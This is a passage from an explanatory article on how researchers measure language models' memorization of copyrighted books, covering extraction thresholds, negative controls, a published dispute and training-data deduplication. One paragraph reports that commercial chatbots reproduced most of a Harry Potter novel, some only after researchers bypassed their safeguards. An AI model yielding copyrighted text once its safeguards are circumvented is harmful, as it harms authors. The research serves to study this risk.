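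The researchers therefore ran a separate experiment on *Harry Potter*, in which Llama 3.1 70B regenerated the whole novel. The prompt was only "Mr. and Mrs. D", which is six tokens, preceded by a start-of-text marker. The program fed the model's output back to it and dropped the oldest text, so the model was soon working entirely from words it had generated itself. The researchers used beam search, a deterministic method that follows several promising continuations at once and ends with the most probable one it has found. The program also supplied chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter.

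The output differed from the original mostly in spacing, capital letters and italics marks, but very occasionally the model skipped a one-line paragraph. Novelists often give a decisive sentence its own paragraph, and the 99.2% similarity score doesn't show whether the model skipped one of those or a line like "He nodded." In a 90,000-word novel, a gap of 0.8% would be 720 words, four times the length of the murder novel's confession.

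The researchers describe *Harry Potter* as an extreme case, unlike most books they tested, but it is not the only one. In *Memorization*, a separate team, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), used Llama 3 70B to reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* with very high similarity from its first 500 tokens. They also extracted large parts of several other books piece by piece, but not of every book they tried. Extraction rates were higher for more popular books.

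### Counting near-verbatim copies

The measurements so far require every token of a suffix to match, which is stricter than the legal test of substantial similarity. They can therefore miss an otherwise memorized passage because of one unlikely token. The researchers limit the model to its 40 most likely tokens at each step, so if any token of the real text falls outside those 40, the exact suffix has a probability of zero.

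Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, count small differences as matches. They use edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, and allow up to five edits in a 50-token suffix. The near-verbatim extraction probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the acceptable versions:

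$$p_{z,\varepsilon} = \sum_{v:\ \text{dist}(v,\,s)\,\le\,\varepsilon} \Pr(v \mid \text{prefix})$$

Here *s* is the real suffix, *v* is any 50-token continuation, and ε is the number of edits allowed.

This sum has too many terms to compute directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, allowing only two replacements produces more than a trillion versions. Sampling is also slow. If the true probability is 1%, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one match. A reliable estimate at the 0.1% threshold takes about 100,000 samples per sequence.

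Decoding-constrained beam search avoids most of that work. At each step the algorithm keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations, extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens, and again keeps the best 20. After the last token it has up to 800 complete continuations, each with an exact probability. The researchers discard those more than five edits from the real suffix and add up the probabilities of the rest. The total can't exceed the true probability of a near-match, but it may be too low because the search can drop some near-matches along the way. The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples.

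For the careless-people passage in Llama 1 13B, the exact probability was about 14%, and the near-verbatim total was at least 72%. The choice of method also changes the average rate considerably. These are the results for OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, on a sample of Wikipedia sequences:

| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
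| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Measurements of the same model on the same text can differ by more than a factor of four. Cooper and colleagues found 4,324 extractable sequences from *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2 70B when they counted near-verbatim copies as well as exact ones. Exact matching would have missed 1,606 of these, including 1,289 that had zero probability of being reproduced exactly. The differences were typically small, such as a space after a dash, an alternative spelling or a slight change of syntax. The researchers suggest the model may have been trained on several editions of the novel.

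Allowing five edits brings the measurement closer to what a reader would call a copy of ordinary prose, but it could be misleading for a short central passage because the method treats all tokens alike. In the murder novel, deleting "not" from "I did not leave him alive" would reverse the confession, yet it counts as a single edit, the same as removing a comma.

### Books in commercial chatbots

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their main models, so outside researchers generally can't compute coverage for them. They have to compare the product's output with the book. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), by Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper, Sanmi Koyejo and Percy Liang, did this with four commercial models from 2025. The researchers measured near-verbatim recall, which is roughly the share of a book they recovered in long, nearly exact blocks.

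Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3%, both without the researchers trying to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced text only after the researchers had bypassed their safeguards. Claude then sometimes output whole books nearly word for word, in one case reproducing 95.8% of the text. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, after reproducing 4.0%.

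The researchers used different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models. Coverage estimates what is in the weights, while recall also depends on how well the product's safeguards work and how hard the researchers tried to extract the text. GPT-4.1 may therefore have memorized far more than 4%. Even 4% could be harmful, since in the murder novel it would be 3,600 words, 20 times the length of the confession.

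### Every character counts equally

Coverage, recall and similarity scores all treat a book as a quantity of text. In the coverage formula, each character adds 1/*L*, wherever it appears in the book. The models reproduced almost nothing of David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* except the copyright notice, and those characters count towards coverage as much as the play's last lines would.

The model imagined at the start that memorized only the confession would have coverage of 0.2%. That is less than the 0.38% that Llama 3.1 70B has for *Sandman Slim*, which Cooper and colleagues describe as "hardly memorized at all". Their description is correct about volume, but 0.38% of a 90,000-word novel is about 340 words, and the percentage doesn't show which words they are.

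High coverage leaves a similar uncertainty. At 96.3%, more than 3,000 words of the murder novel would still be missing, and the confession could be among them. In *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the team could not extract parts of the text between roughly 75,000 and 120,000 characters into the file at any prefix length it tried. Coverage would be the same whether those parts contained one of Coates's main arguments or an aside.

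The underlying data does include location. Before computing coverage, the researchers have a probability for every window, and they draw heatmaps that show the highest probability at each point in the book. Anyone who knew where the confession began and ended could find it on the heatmap, or apply the coverage formula to those 180 words alone. About five suffixes laid end to end would span the confession. If three of them passed the threshold, coverage of the confession would be about 60%, and coverage of the novel would rise by about 0.12 percentage points.

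## Can a short but central passage count as evidence?

The murder novel's 180-word confession is long enough for these methods, but many central passages are shorter. The press extracts in *Infopaq* were 11 words long, and some of the Ford quotations in *Harper & Row* were about the same length. The usual minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, would exclude passages that short.

Lawyers have reason to share that caution. Copyright forbids copying, so a writer who arrives at the same sentence independently has not infringed. If a model outputs a dozen words that match a central passage in a novel, the novelist still has to show that the model got them from the novel.

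### Why short matches mislead

A good language model can often guess the next few words of a text it has never seen, because many sentences end in a stock phrase, a job title or a name that appeared a few lines earlier. A coincidental match becomes much less likely as the passage gets longer, since each further token is another chance for the model to guess wrong.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after that data ended. Given a 50-token prefix, the model produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the passages it had never seen. Guessing alone would therefore account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization. When the model had to produce the next 50 tokens, the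 rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single match that turned out to be in the training data.

A prompt can also supply the answer, as when Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat a *Star Trek* monologue. When told to repeat passages word for word, a chatbot version of OLMo succeeded with 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of unseen ones.

Subtler versions of that test occur in published work. An earlier team had searched for strange-looking prompts that made a model output a chosen sentence, and counted the sentence as memorized if the prompt was shorter than the sentence. With a slightly modified version of that method, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce both Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The prompt for Brunson's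 remark contained several of his words. The model may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but this method can't show that it did.

### Books the model never saw

The remedy is to run the same test on text the model can't have memorized, as a negative control. Any success on that text is a false positive. In the 200-book study, Cooper and colleagues ran two sets of controls, with 50-token suffixes and prefixes of up to 800 tokens.

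The first test used Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, and Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 reproduced text from only four small parts of the book. These were famous quotations that it had very likely seen elsewhere, including lines from the King James Bible and from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech.

They then tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, nothing came near the study's 0.1% threshold. In Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the most predictable of about 62,000 sequences had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

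The controls support the method for ordinary prose, but the exceptions matter for central passages, because a model could learn the sentences that reviewers quote and fans post online without ever seeing the book. When Phi 4 produces Obama's words, it has memorized them, though not necessarily from Coates. Similarly, if a model reproduced the confession, we couldn't tell from that alone whether the developer had trained it on the novel or only on reviews that quoted it.

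### What 10⁻²⁷ means

Negative controls can also set the threshold. Cooper and colleagues score a candidate passage by its extraction probability and then score *N* comparable passages the model can't have seen. They compute

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate}}{N + 1}$$

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate, the result is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A researcher who accepts only results of 1% or less will wrongly call an unseen passage memorized at most 1% of the time, provided the controls are comparable. This limit applies to each passage separately, so a researcher who tests 1,000 unseen passages should expect up to ten false alarms.

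The probability a suffix needs to count as evidence depends heavily on its length. In the Wikipedia experiment, a 10-token suffix could pass a strict test only if the model gave it a probability above 95%, while about 0.0009% was enough for a 50-token suffix. Almost any article contains a few short stretches that a good model can predict almost with certainty, but hardly any unseen text stays that predictable for 50 tokens.

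For whole books, the researchers paired four titles that Meta had used in training with later books by the same authors, such as Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with his 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They removed quotations of older works from the later books, because Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven". They then found the most predictable 50-token stretch in each later book and used its probability as the threshold for the earlier one. The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

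A threshold of 10⁻²⁷ means that the model gave no 50-token stretch of the author's own prose in the unseen book a probability higher than that, which is an average of about 29% per token. The threshold is not the chance of error. If a passage in the older book scores above it, the passage is more predictable than any such stretch in the unseen book, and memorization is the most likely explanation.

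Even at the highest of the four thresholds, 10⁻²¹, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a passage that just meets it. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by the calibrated threshold, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Both figures are correct, so an author and a developer could each cite a different one.

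The thresholds also depend on the test conditions. With long prefixes, the most predictable sequence in *Great Big Beautiful Life* had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, well above all four book thresholds. Controls therefore need the same prefix length and kind of prose as the passages under test.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

How long a passage must be to count as evidence became a public dispute in 2026. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested altered versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books. They reported that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, with single verbatim stretches of more than 460 words.

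The percentage comes from a measure called book memorization coverage. The researchers split each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one at about half its length. The model under test then wrote 100 passages from each summary. Every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book counted as covered, unless the same five-word run was also in the summary.

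Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, called this procedure invalid. Cooper sent the lead author some objections in March and went public in September, after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the criticized paper in lawsuits. Cooper's own coverage measure is the main alternative, so the dispute is partly between competitors, but the criticisms can be checked.

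Five words is far fewer than 37, and a phrase such as "two cups on the table" could occur in any novel. With 100 attempts per excerpt, the models wrote about 100 times as much text as each book contains, so they had many chances to produce such phrases. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper found that the paper reported 20–51% coverage even though no single output contained a matching stretch longer than 20 words.

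The summaries could also supply words that are then counted as memorized. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the book. No five consecutive words of that phrase appear in the summary, so all eight count as memorized.

Cooper's other main complaint was that the team had not run its whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. The team had run a different control and described the result as "near-zero extraction", although GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* in that control. Cooper objected that the team can't call a score near zero in a control and treat the same score as a fifth of a book in its main results.

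The missing cost figures matter for assessing market harm. Cooper estimated that the GPT-4o tests alone cost about $11,500, and asked why anyone would pay hundreds of dollars for scattered fragments of a book they could buy whole. Nobody could put the fragments in order without a copy of the book, and the summaries were also made from a copy.

Cooper accepted that the long stretches were genuine extraction. A single output that matches 200 consecutive words can't come from rearranging a summary.

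A revised version of the paper contains new analyses that answer some of this, although it doesn't cite Cooper's note. Liu and colleagues now break down coverage by match length. In the larger of their two sets of experiments, average coverage was 48.5%, but 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6% of the covered words, or under 3% of the average book, were in matches of 50 words or more. That share was far higher for some books. GPT-4o covered 91.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and matches of at least 50 words accounted for 68.9% of the whole book.

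In the revision, the researchers also estimated chance coverage by scoring each of 30 books against text the models had written for unrelated books. Coverage averaged 11.1%, nearly a third of the 35.2% average in the smaller set of experiments. This control measures overlap from common phrases, but it can't detect leakage from summaries, because a summary of one novel doesn't contain the names and events of another.

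To test for leaks, the team checked whether the models produced longer verbatim matches when a summary had more in common with its excerpt, and found almost no relationship. But they used the longest match for each excerpt, and Cooper had never blamed leaks for long matches. Cooper's concern was about matches of five to nine words, and on average a summary contained 57% of the names in its excerpt.

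The control Cooper asked for is still the best way to settle this, and it need not be expensive. Cooper estimates that running the procedure on one recent book with GPT-4o would cost about $140.

The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than the 85–90% figure. These models have memorized long stretches of some books, and GPT-4o has memorized about two-thirds of *Coraline*. Some of those stretches are arguably central. For Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different prompts produced the same excerpt, and in the outputs that Liu and colleagues print, the recurring text is the narrator's answer to the question of who he is. Most of the remaining coverage is fragments too short to show whether a model has memorized anything that matters.

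### Counting Ford's words

A 50-token minimum would also exclude much of what the Supreme Court thought important in *Harper & Row*. These seven quotations, all marked in the appendix to the opinion, concern Nixon and the pardon:

| What Ford describes | Words (approx.) | At least 37? |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon's contempt for weakness and for the press | 53 | Yes |
| Nixon in hospital | 50 | Yes |
| Nixon's assurances that he was not involved in Watergate | 31 | No |
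| How pride affected Nixon's sense of right and wrong | 19 | No |
| What might have collapsed if Ford had spoken out | 15 | No |
| That compassion for Nixon did not prompt the pardon | 12 | No |
| Wanting to get "the monkey off my back" | 12 | No |

Only two of the seven passages reach the minimum, although they contain just over half of the 192 words. The two shortest give Ford's reasons for the pardon, the subject *Time* had paid for. If a model had written *The Nation*'s article, a researcher following the usual standard would have recorded the hospital scene and missed Ford's explanation.

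A researcher testing the memoir itself could get around part of this problem by using a 50-token suffix that includes the short sentence and its neighbours. This would detect memorization if the model had memorized the whole page, but it would miss a model that had learned only the quotable sentence, perhaps from news coverage, because that model would get the surrounding words wrong.

### Ways to test a short passage

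One solution is to calibrate a separate threshold for short passages. Suppose the last line of the murder novel is 10 tokens long. A researcher would compare the probability the model gives that line with the probabilities it gives many other 10-token lines it has never seen. In the Wikipedia experiment, a line passed only if the model gave it a probability close to 100%, which it might well do for a memorized last line. If the model gave the line only a 60% chance, the researcher could not claim that the model had memorized it, though it may still have done so.

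Choosing the comparison lines is hard. The last line of a novel differs from a line in the middle of a Wikipedia article, and the story before it may make it easier to predict. Fair controls would be the last lines of recent novels in the same genre, each with its own preceding text as the prefix. For some authors a close match is impossible. Cooper and colleagues point out that Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, so a researcher would have to use recent mysteries by other writers and report that choice.

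Another option is to pool several passages. Cooper accepts in a footnote that short matches could add up to valid evidence if researchers calibrated the total against a negative control. Suppose an expert picks seven 10-token lines from a novel, and the model correctly guesses a line it hasn't seen 1.84% of the time, as OLMo did on Wikipedia. If the guesses are independent, the model would get at least one of the seven right about 12% of the time, so a single match is weak evidence. It would get three or more right only about once in 5,000 such tests.

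The guesses probably aren't independent, since lines from one novel share names and a style. It would be safer to pick seven lines from each of 99 recent novels in the same way and count how many of those sets score as well as the original set. If none does, the formula above gives 1/100, or 1%. This would be evidence that the model had memorized something from the original set, but it wouldn't show which line, and a court might care about only one of them.

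With either method, the expert has to choose the central passages before anyone runs the model. A novel has thousands of short sentences, and some will match the model's output by chance. Someone who looked at the matches first could nearly always find one to call central.

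## Are a book's famous passages memorized more, and does removing duplicates change that?

An expert who marks a novel's central passages in advance will probably mark some that readers already quote. Models reproduce such passages more readily than the surrounding text, and can sometimes do so without having been trained on the book.

### Where the memorized text lies

Cooper and colleagues' heatmaps for the 200-book study show where the memorized text lies in each book. The clearest pattern is in Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, where seven large models (four from Meta and one each from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google) had memorized the same two places, roughly 170,000 and 480,000 characters into the file. Both contain famous quotations that many websites repeat. The four companies trained their models separately, so the shared result probably comes from web text that all four collected.

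Results from Phi 4 support that reading. Microsoft trained the model on synthetic text, licensed websites and public-domain books, yet it reproduced lines from *Beloved*. Readers have posted all of those lines several times on sites such as Goodreads. The model also reproduced parts of *Harry Potter*, and the researchers found each of those sequences on at least three web pages. They extracted only the copyright notice from Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her*.

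A famous passage in a book may be a quotation from another source. For example, Phi 4 reproduced lines from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* that Coates had quoted from the Bible and Barack Obama.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the model that memorizes most, coverage of *Beloved* rises from 12.5% with short prompts to nearly 80% with long ones. The model had therefore memorized most of the novel, and the famous passages were among the parts that short prompts could extract. For this model, fame seems to affect how easily a passage can be extracted more than whether the model memorized it. Ease of extraction still matters in practice, because few users will type in 600 words of a novel to get the next line.

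Coates's book also contains the best example of a central passage that a model has memorized far better than other parts of the same book. "The Case for Reparations", which *The Atlantic* published in 2014, is probably the essay most readers would call central to the collection. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the essay's 19-word first sentence, the model wrote about 10,000 words that matched the first 68% of the essay almost exactly. They could not extract some long stretches elsewhere in the book at any prefix length.

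### From quotable to memorized

A likely explanation is that people repeat sentences that are easy to quote, and copies build up on the web pages that developers collect. The model is then trained on these sentences many times and memorizes them. Researchers have evidence for each step, though from different kinds of text.

The first step depends partly on wording. *You had me at hello* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues, 2012) used about 1,000 film scripts to compare lines that users of the film site IMDb had listed as memorable with other lines of the same length, spoken nearby by the same character. In roughly 60% of the 2,200 or so pairs, the memorable line used less common words, though its grammar was ordinary. Memorable lines were also easier to reuse elsewhere because they had fewer pronouns such as "he" and "they" and fewer past-tense verbs. People who had not seen the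 films could often pick the memorable line, and about 11,300 people who took the test online were right 72% of the time.

By those measures, the murder novel's confession is hard to quote. It is likely to be in the past tense and full of "she" and "him", and it depends on everything the reader has learned so far. Reviewers also have a good reason to leave it out. So the confession may have few copies online even though it matters most to the plot, while a neat remark about marriage in chapter two has thousands. The remark is closer to the heart of the work in the *Campbell* sense of the part people would recognize, but the confession is closer in the Ford case's sense of the part a magazine would pay for.

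For the second step, Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted copies directly. The training data for OLMo 2 and Pythia is public, and a public index counts how often any exact string appears in it. Nik Khah looked up twelve famous lines, including the openings of several novels and lines from *Hamlet* and the Gettysburg Address. Half of them appeared roughly 1,200 times or more in OLMo 2's data. Ordinary sentences from the middle of six well-known novels typically appeared tens of times.

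Nik Khah then tested whether a small OLMo 2 model found the real sentences easier to predict than text that was not in the data, mostly the same kind of sentence with one word changed to a near-synonym. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect:

| Copies of the sentence in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.66 |
| 10–99 | 0.59 |
| 100–999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines (median about 1,200) | 0.83 |

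Only the famous lines stood out. Below 1,000 copies, extra copies made no visible difference, and scores are above 0.5 mostly because an author's own word fits a sentence better than a substitute does, even for a model that has never seen the sentence.

The sentences with thousands of copies were also the famous ones in both sets of training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of copying from whatever else makes a line famous. One result points towards memorization, though it comes from only twelve famous lines. In the smallest model, the original wording of these lines was typically about 1.7 times as probable per token as the altered wording, and in a model 13 times larger it was about 2.5 times as probable. The lines were equally famous in both tests, and larger models memorize more.

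Researchers can separate the effect of fame from the effect of duplication by controlling the number of copies. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained their own models and inserted chosen passages into the data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, after deleting other documents that contained them. The more copies they inserted, the more the models memorized. Whether a passage came from a popular or an obscure book made no noticeable difference in their smaller models and only a slight one in the larger ones. This suggests that models memorize famous text mainly because there are more copies of it. However, the researchers sampled short passages from each book, so they did not test famous lines specifically.

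Two of their other findings suggest why models might memorize quotations especially well. The same number of copies left a weaker trace when the whole training set was five times larger, so adding data dilutes a novel that appears only once. It may not dilute a quotation, because a collection with five times as many web pages probably has about five times as many that quote it. The trace of passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training had also faded by the end, but a line on thousands of different pages would keep coming up throughout training. Nobody has tested either point on real quotations.

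### Boilerplate, openings and whole books

Much of the memorized text in the 200-book study was material that people don't quote, such as copyright notices, publishers' addresses, chapter lists and author biographies. This fits the last step of the explanation, since nearly identical notices appear in thousands of books. It also means that researchers can't assume a passage is important because a model has memorized it.

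Results from openings are harder to interpret. Karamolegkou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models*, gave models the first 50 tokens of best-sellers or asked chatbots for the first page. The models reproduced more text from books with more Goodreads reviews and more editions. The study did not test the middles of the books, so it can't show whether models memorize openings better than other parts. Other evidence suggests that they do. The model scored 0.90 on Nik Khah's first test, which used opening lines, and Nik Khah then left out the first and last tenth of every novel. Memorable film lines also cluster near the beginning of a script, and even more near the end.

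A model may also give the line that people remember as a book's opening instead of the actual first line. When asked for the first line of *Pinocchio*, GPT-3.5 answered that once upon a time there was a piece of wood. That sentence comes a few lines into the book, after the narrator makes a deliberate false start.

The link between popularity and memorization also holds beyond a book's opening pages. Ma and colleagues cut the first 2,000 and last 5,000 tokens from 32 public-domain books and still found a correlation of 0.5 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and how much of its text they could extract. That correlation leaves much of the variation unexplained, and Goodreads ratings are only a rough guide to how many copies of a book a developer collected.

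Whole copies of *1984* in the training data may explain why Llama 3.1 70B memorized all of it. Quotation can't, because hardly anyone quotes most of the book's sentences. Nik Khah counted how often twelve passages from the middles of novels appeared in the data, and the counts mostly stayed the same as the passages grew from 6 words to 40, as they would if the data held many complete copies. Popular books are therefore probably duplicated both as complete texts and as isolated quotations.

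Cooper and colleagues doubt that duplicates fully explain why Llama 3.1 70B memorizes more than earlier Llama models of similar size. It also memorizes more than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, which is better at predicting text in general. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than their predecessors, so each book made up a smaller share of the training data. That alone should have made the models memorize less. The researchers say they don't know exactly what is happening. When a model has memorized a whole book, it has memorized the central passages too.

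### How developers remove duplicates

Developers have been removing repeated text since researchers showed that it causes memorization and wastes training time. They usually do it in stages:

1. **Identical documents.** A program computes a short fingerprint of each document and discards any document whose fingerprint it has already seen. The team behind *The Nordic Pile* (2023), a collection of Scandinavian-language text, did this first because it is cheap and leaves less work for the next stage.
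2. **Nearly identical documents.** The program breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and compares the sets of runs. If two sets are similar enough, it discards one document. According to *FOLD* (2026), which describes a faster way of doing this, it is now the dominant technique for text.
3. **Repeated passages.** The program looks for long strings that appear in more than one place, even when the documents around them are different, and cuts them out.

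The usual measure of similarity in the second stage is the Jaccard index. If *A* and *B* are the sets of word runs in two documents, it is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The similarity of two documents is the number of runs of text they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together. A common cut-off for treating them as duplicates is 0.8. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so programs compress each document's set of runs into a short signature and compare only documents whose signatures are alike.

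Katherine Lee and colleagues developed a method for the third stage in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). They joined the whole dataset into one long string, then sorted every ending of that string alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Endings that start the same way are next to each other in the list, so "ana" and "anana" show that "ana" occurs twice. A program can therefore find repeats by comparing neighbours instead of every pair of endings.

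A survey, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), reports that early work by Lee's team found up to 19.4% exact and 13.6% near duplicates in four standard datasets. The team trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on the original and deduplicated versions of one dataset. Without a prompt, the models trained on deduplicated data produced a tenth as much memorized text. According to Nik Khah, Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel showed in 2022 that methods for detecting memorized sequences work little better than chance on text that appears only once in the training data.

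A model trained on a cleaned dataset can still memorize text. In Lee's experiment, the models trained on cleaned data still completed a passage more often when the prompt came from text with duplicates in the original data. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) removes near duplicates at the 0.8 cut-off to study the memorization that duplication doesn't explain.

### Why a short quotation survives

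Suppose two reviewers each write 600 words about the murder novel and both quote the same 20-word line. If the program uses runs of five words, each review has 596 of them, and 16 come from the quotation. The two reviews share 16 of 1,176 distinct runs, a similarity of about 1.4%, while the cut-off is 80%. The quotation alone would bring two pages to the cut-off only if each page were about 22 words long.

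The program should keep both reviews, since they are different documents. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a large web dataset, explains that repeated passages get through partly because a passage may be too small a part of its page, or a single page may contain repeated passages from many sources. A web page of favourite quotations is an example of the second case.

The third stage searches inside documents, but only for long strings, usually at least about 50 tokens, or 37 words, so it misses the 20-word line. The famous sentence about careless people in *The Great Gatsby* is long enough, at 43 words, but only if every copy is identical. If one website puts a dash after "Daisy" and another puts a comma, the longest stretch they share is the 36 words that follow, or about 48 tokens, which is just under the minimum.

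Models can learn from copies that don't match exactly. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted artificial sequences in a model's training data, then tested whether it was possible to tell that the model had seen them. With ten copies of a sequence, the test scored 0.90 on the same scale as Nik Khah's. With four tokens replaced in each copy, it scored 0.87. The paper also showed that a few evenly spaced changes are enough to get a copy past a 50-token filter. People often make changes like these when they quote from memory or tidy up punctuation.

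Deduplication can also miss repeated passages because of practical shortcuts. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports searching for repeated passages only in documents longer than 6,000 characters, which would exclude most short reviews. The GneissWeb team split its data into sections and cleaned each one separately, so a passage could still recur across sections. An earlier team had prepared the web data that GneissWeb started from, and it removed near-duplicate pages only within each snapshot of the web, so near-duplicates could remain across snapshots.

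A developer could lower the minimum length, but a search for repeated 10-word strings would also catch stock phrases, song titles and legal formulas, and removing them would leave gaps in otherwise normal pages. GneissWeb's method also has a setting for how often a string must recur. A developer could use it to target short strings with thousands of copies, which would include the most famous quotations along with a lot of harmless text.

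Removing duplicates could prevent most memorization of an author's book but leave its most famous line memorized. Imagine that a model has memorized 9,000 words of the murder novel because its training data held dozens of complete copies, and a 30-word quotation because readers posted it everywhere. Removing the extra copies of the novel might reduce the memorized text from about 10% of the novel to 0.03%. The usual measures would then show almost no memorization, but the model would still reproduce the famous quotation word for word. Removing duplicates protects the confession better if reviewers have kept it secret, because its only copies are then in complete texts of the novel, which are the easiest duplicates to find.

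This is an inference from how the methods work, and none of these studies tested it directly. Lee's team measured the total amount of memorized output, not which passages remained. Wei and colleagues inserted each passage as its own document, whereas a quotation usually appears within someone else's page. The closest parallel is in privacy research, where *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) points out that standard deduplication does not target email addresses, because each one may be inside text that appears nowhere else. A direct test would put the same short quotation into thousands of different pages, remove duplicates in the usual way, train a model, and compare how well it memorized the quotation and other sentences from the same book.

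### What a recovered quotation proves about the book

A model can pick up a line of a book from reviews, so Cooper and colleagues limit what they conclude from recovering one. For models whose training data is secret, they infer that the recovered sequence was in the data but not that the whole book was, and they don't claim to know where the sequence came from. In later work, they therefore count a sequence as part of the training data if a near-identical version appears anywhere in it.

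A memorization test can wrongly suggest that a model was trained on a book if the book quotes a well-known text. Sarah Wynn-Williams's *Careless People*, published in 2025, takes its title from *Gatsby* and prints the famous sentence at the front. Llama 3.1 70B had a 2.8% chance of reproducing that quotation exactly, 28 times the study's threshold for memorization, even though Meta had finished training the model in 2024. A researcher who didn't recognize the source would have concluded that Meta had trained the model on *Careless People*.

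When Llama 3.1 70B regenerated *Harry Potter*, one line about Hagrid returning a motorbike to Sirius Black differed from the Books3 file. The model's version, which the researchers first thought it had invented, is the wording of editions printed before 2004. The publisher later changed the line to fix a problem with the plot. For that line, the model must have relied on a copy other than the one in Books3.

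Misquotations can also indicate where a model learned a passage. *LLMs and Memorization* (2024) gives an example in which a user asks a chatbot called Vicuna for a long reading sample of *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Vicuna answers with a numbered list of quotations, much like a page on a quotation website. The list includes two versions of Atticus Finch's remark about courage, one of them a condensed version that isn't Harper Lee's wording. The first item begins with the novel's real opening sentence and continues with an invented one about a rag doll's arm. The list format and the misquotations suggest that Vicuna learned the lines from people who quoted the book. It may still have been trained on the novel itself, because models fail to reproduce many of the books they were trained on.

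Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024), in *Remember to Forget*, tested versions of an earlier OLMo model saved at fourteen points in its training. They gave it passages from novels with one character's name removed and asked for the name. Its scores on *Pride and Prejudice* and another public-domain novel rose sharply near the end of training, where they believe the developers had placed the literature. For *The Silmarillion* and Chaim Potok's *The Chosen*, both in copyright, the model got some names right early on and its scores changed little afterwards. The researchers suggest that it learned these names from excerpts scattered across the web.

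That conclusion is plausible but not firm. The researchers could not match each saved version of the model to the data it had just been trained on, and they tested only four books. A model can also score points by naming a book's main character, who was the right answer 29% of the time in the English passages. ChatGPT answered "Aragorn" four times for *The Silmarillion* and was wrong each time, which looks more like guessing from Tolkien's other books than remembering this one.

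A famous line is poor evidence that the developer copied the novelist's whole book to train the model, because the developer can argue that the model learned the line from the many web pages that quote it. The source matters much less if she claims that the model's outputs copy her writing, since she still owns the copyright in a line that a reviewer has quoted. The reviewer's fair use defence depends on the reviewer's purpose, so the developer would need its own defence. The developer would have a decent argument against market harm, though, since anyone can already read the line for free.

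A better test of whether the developer had the book is to check the text around the quotation. If the model continues past the famous line into the dull paragraph after it, which no website quotes, it probably learned from a complete copy or a long excerpt. The murder novel's confession could be even more useful. If reviewers haven't revealed the ending and the model still produces those 180 words, the novel is the most likely source.

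## What if a model keeps the story and changes the words?

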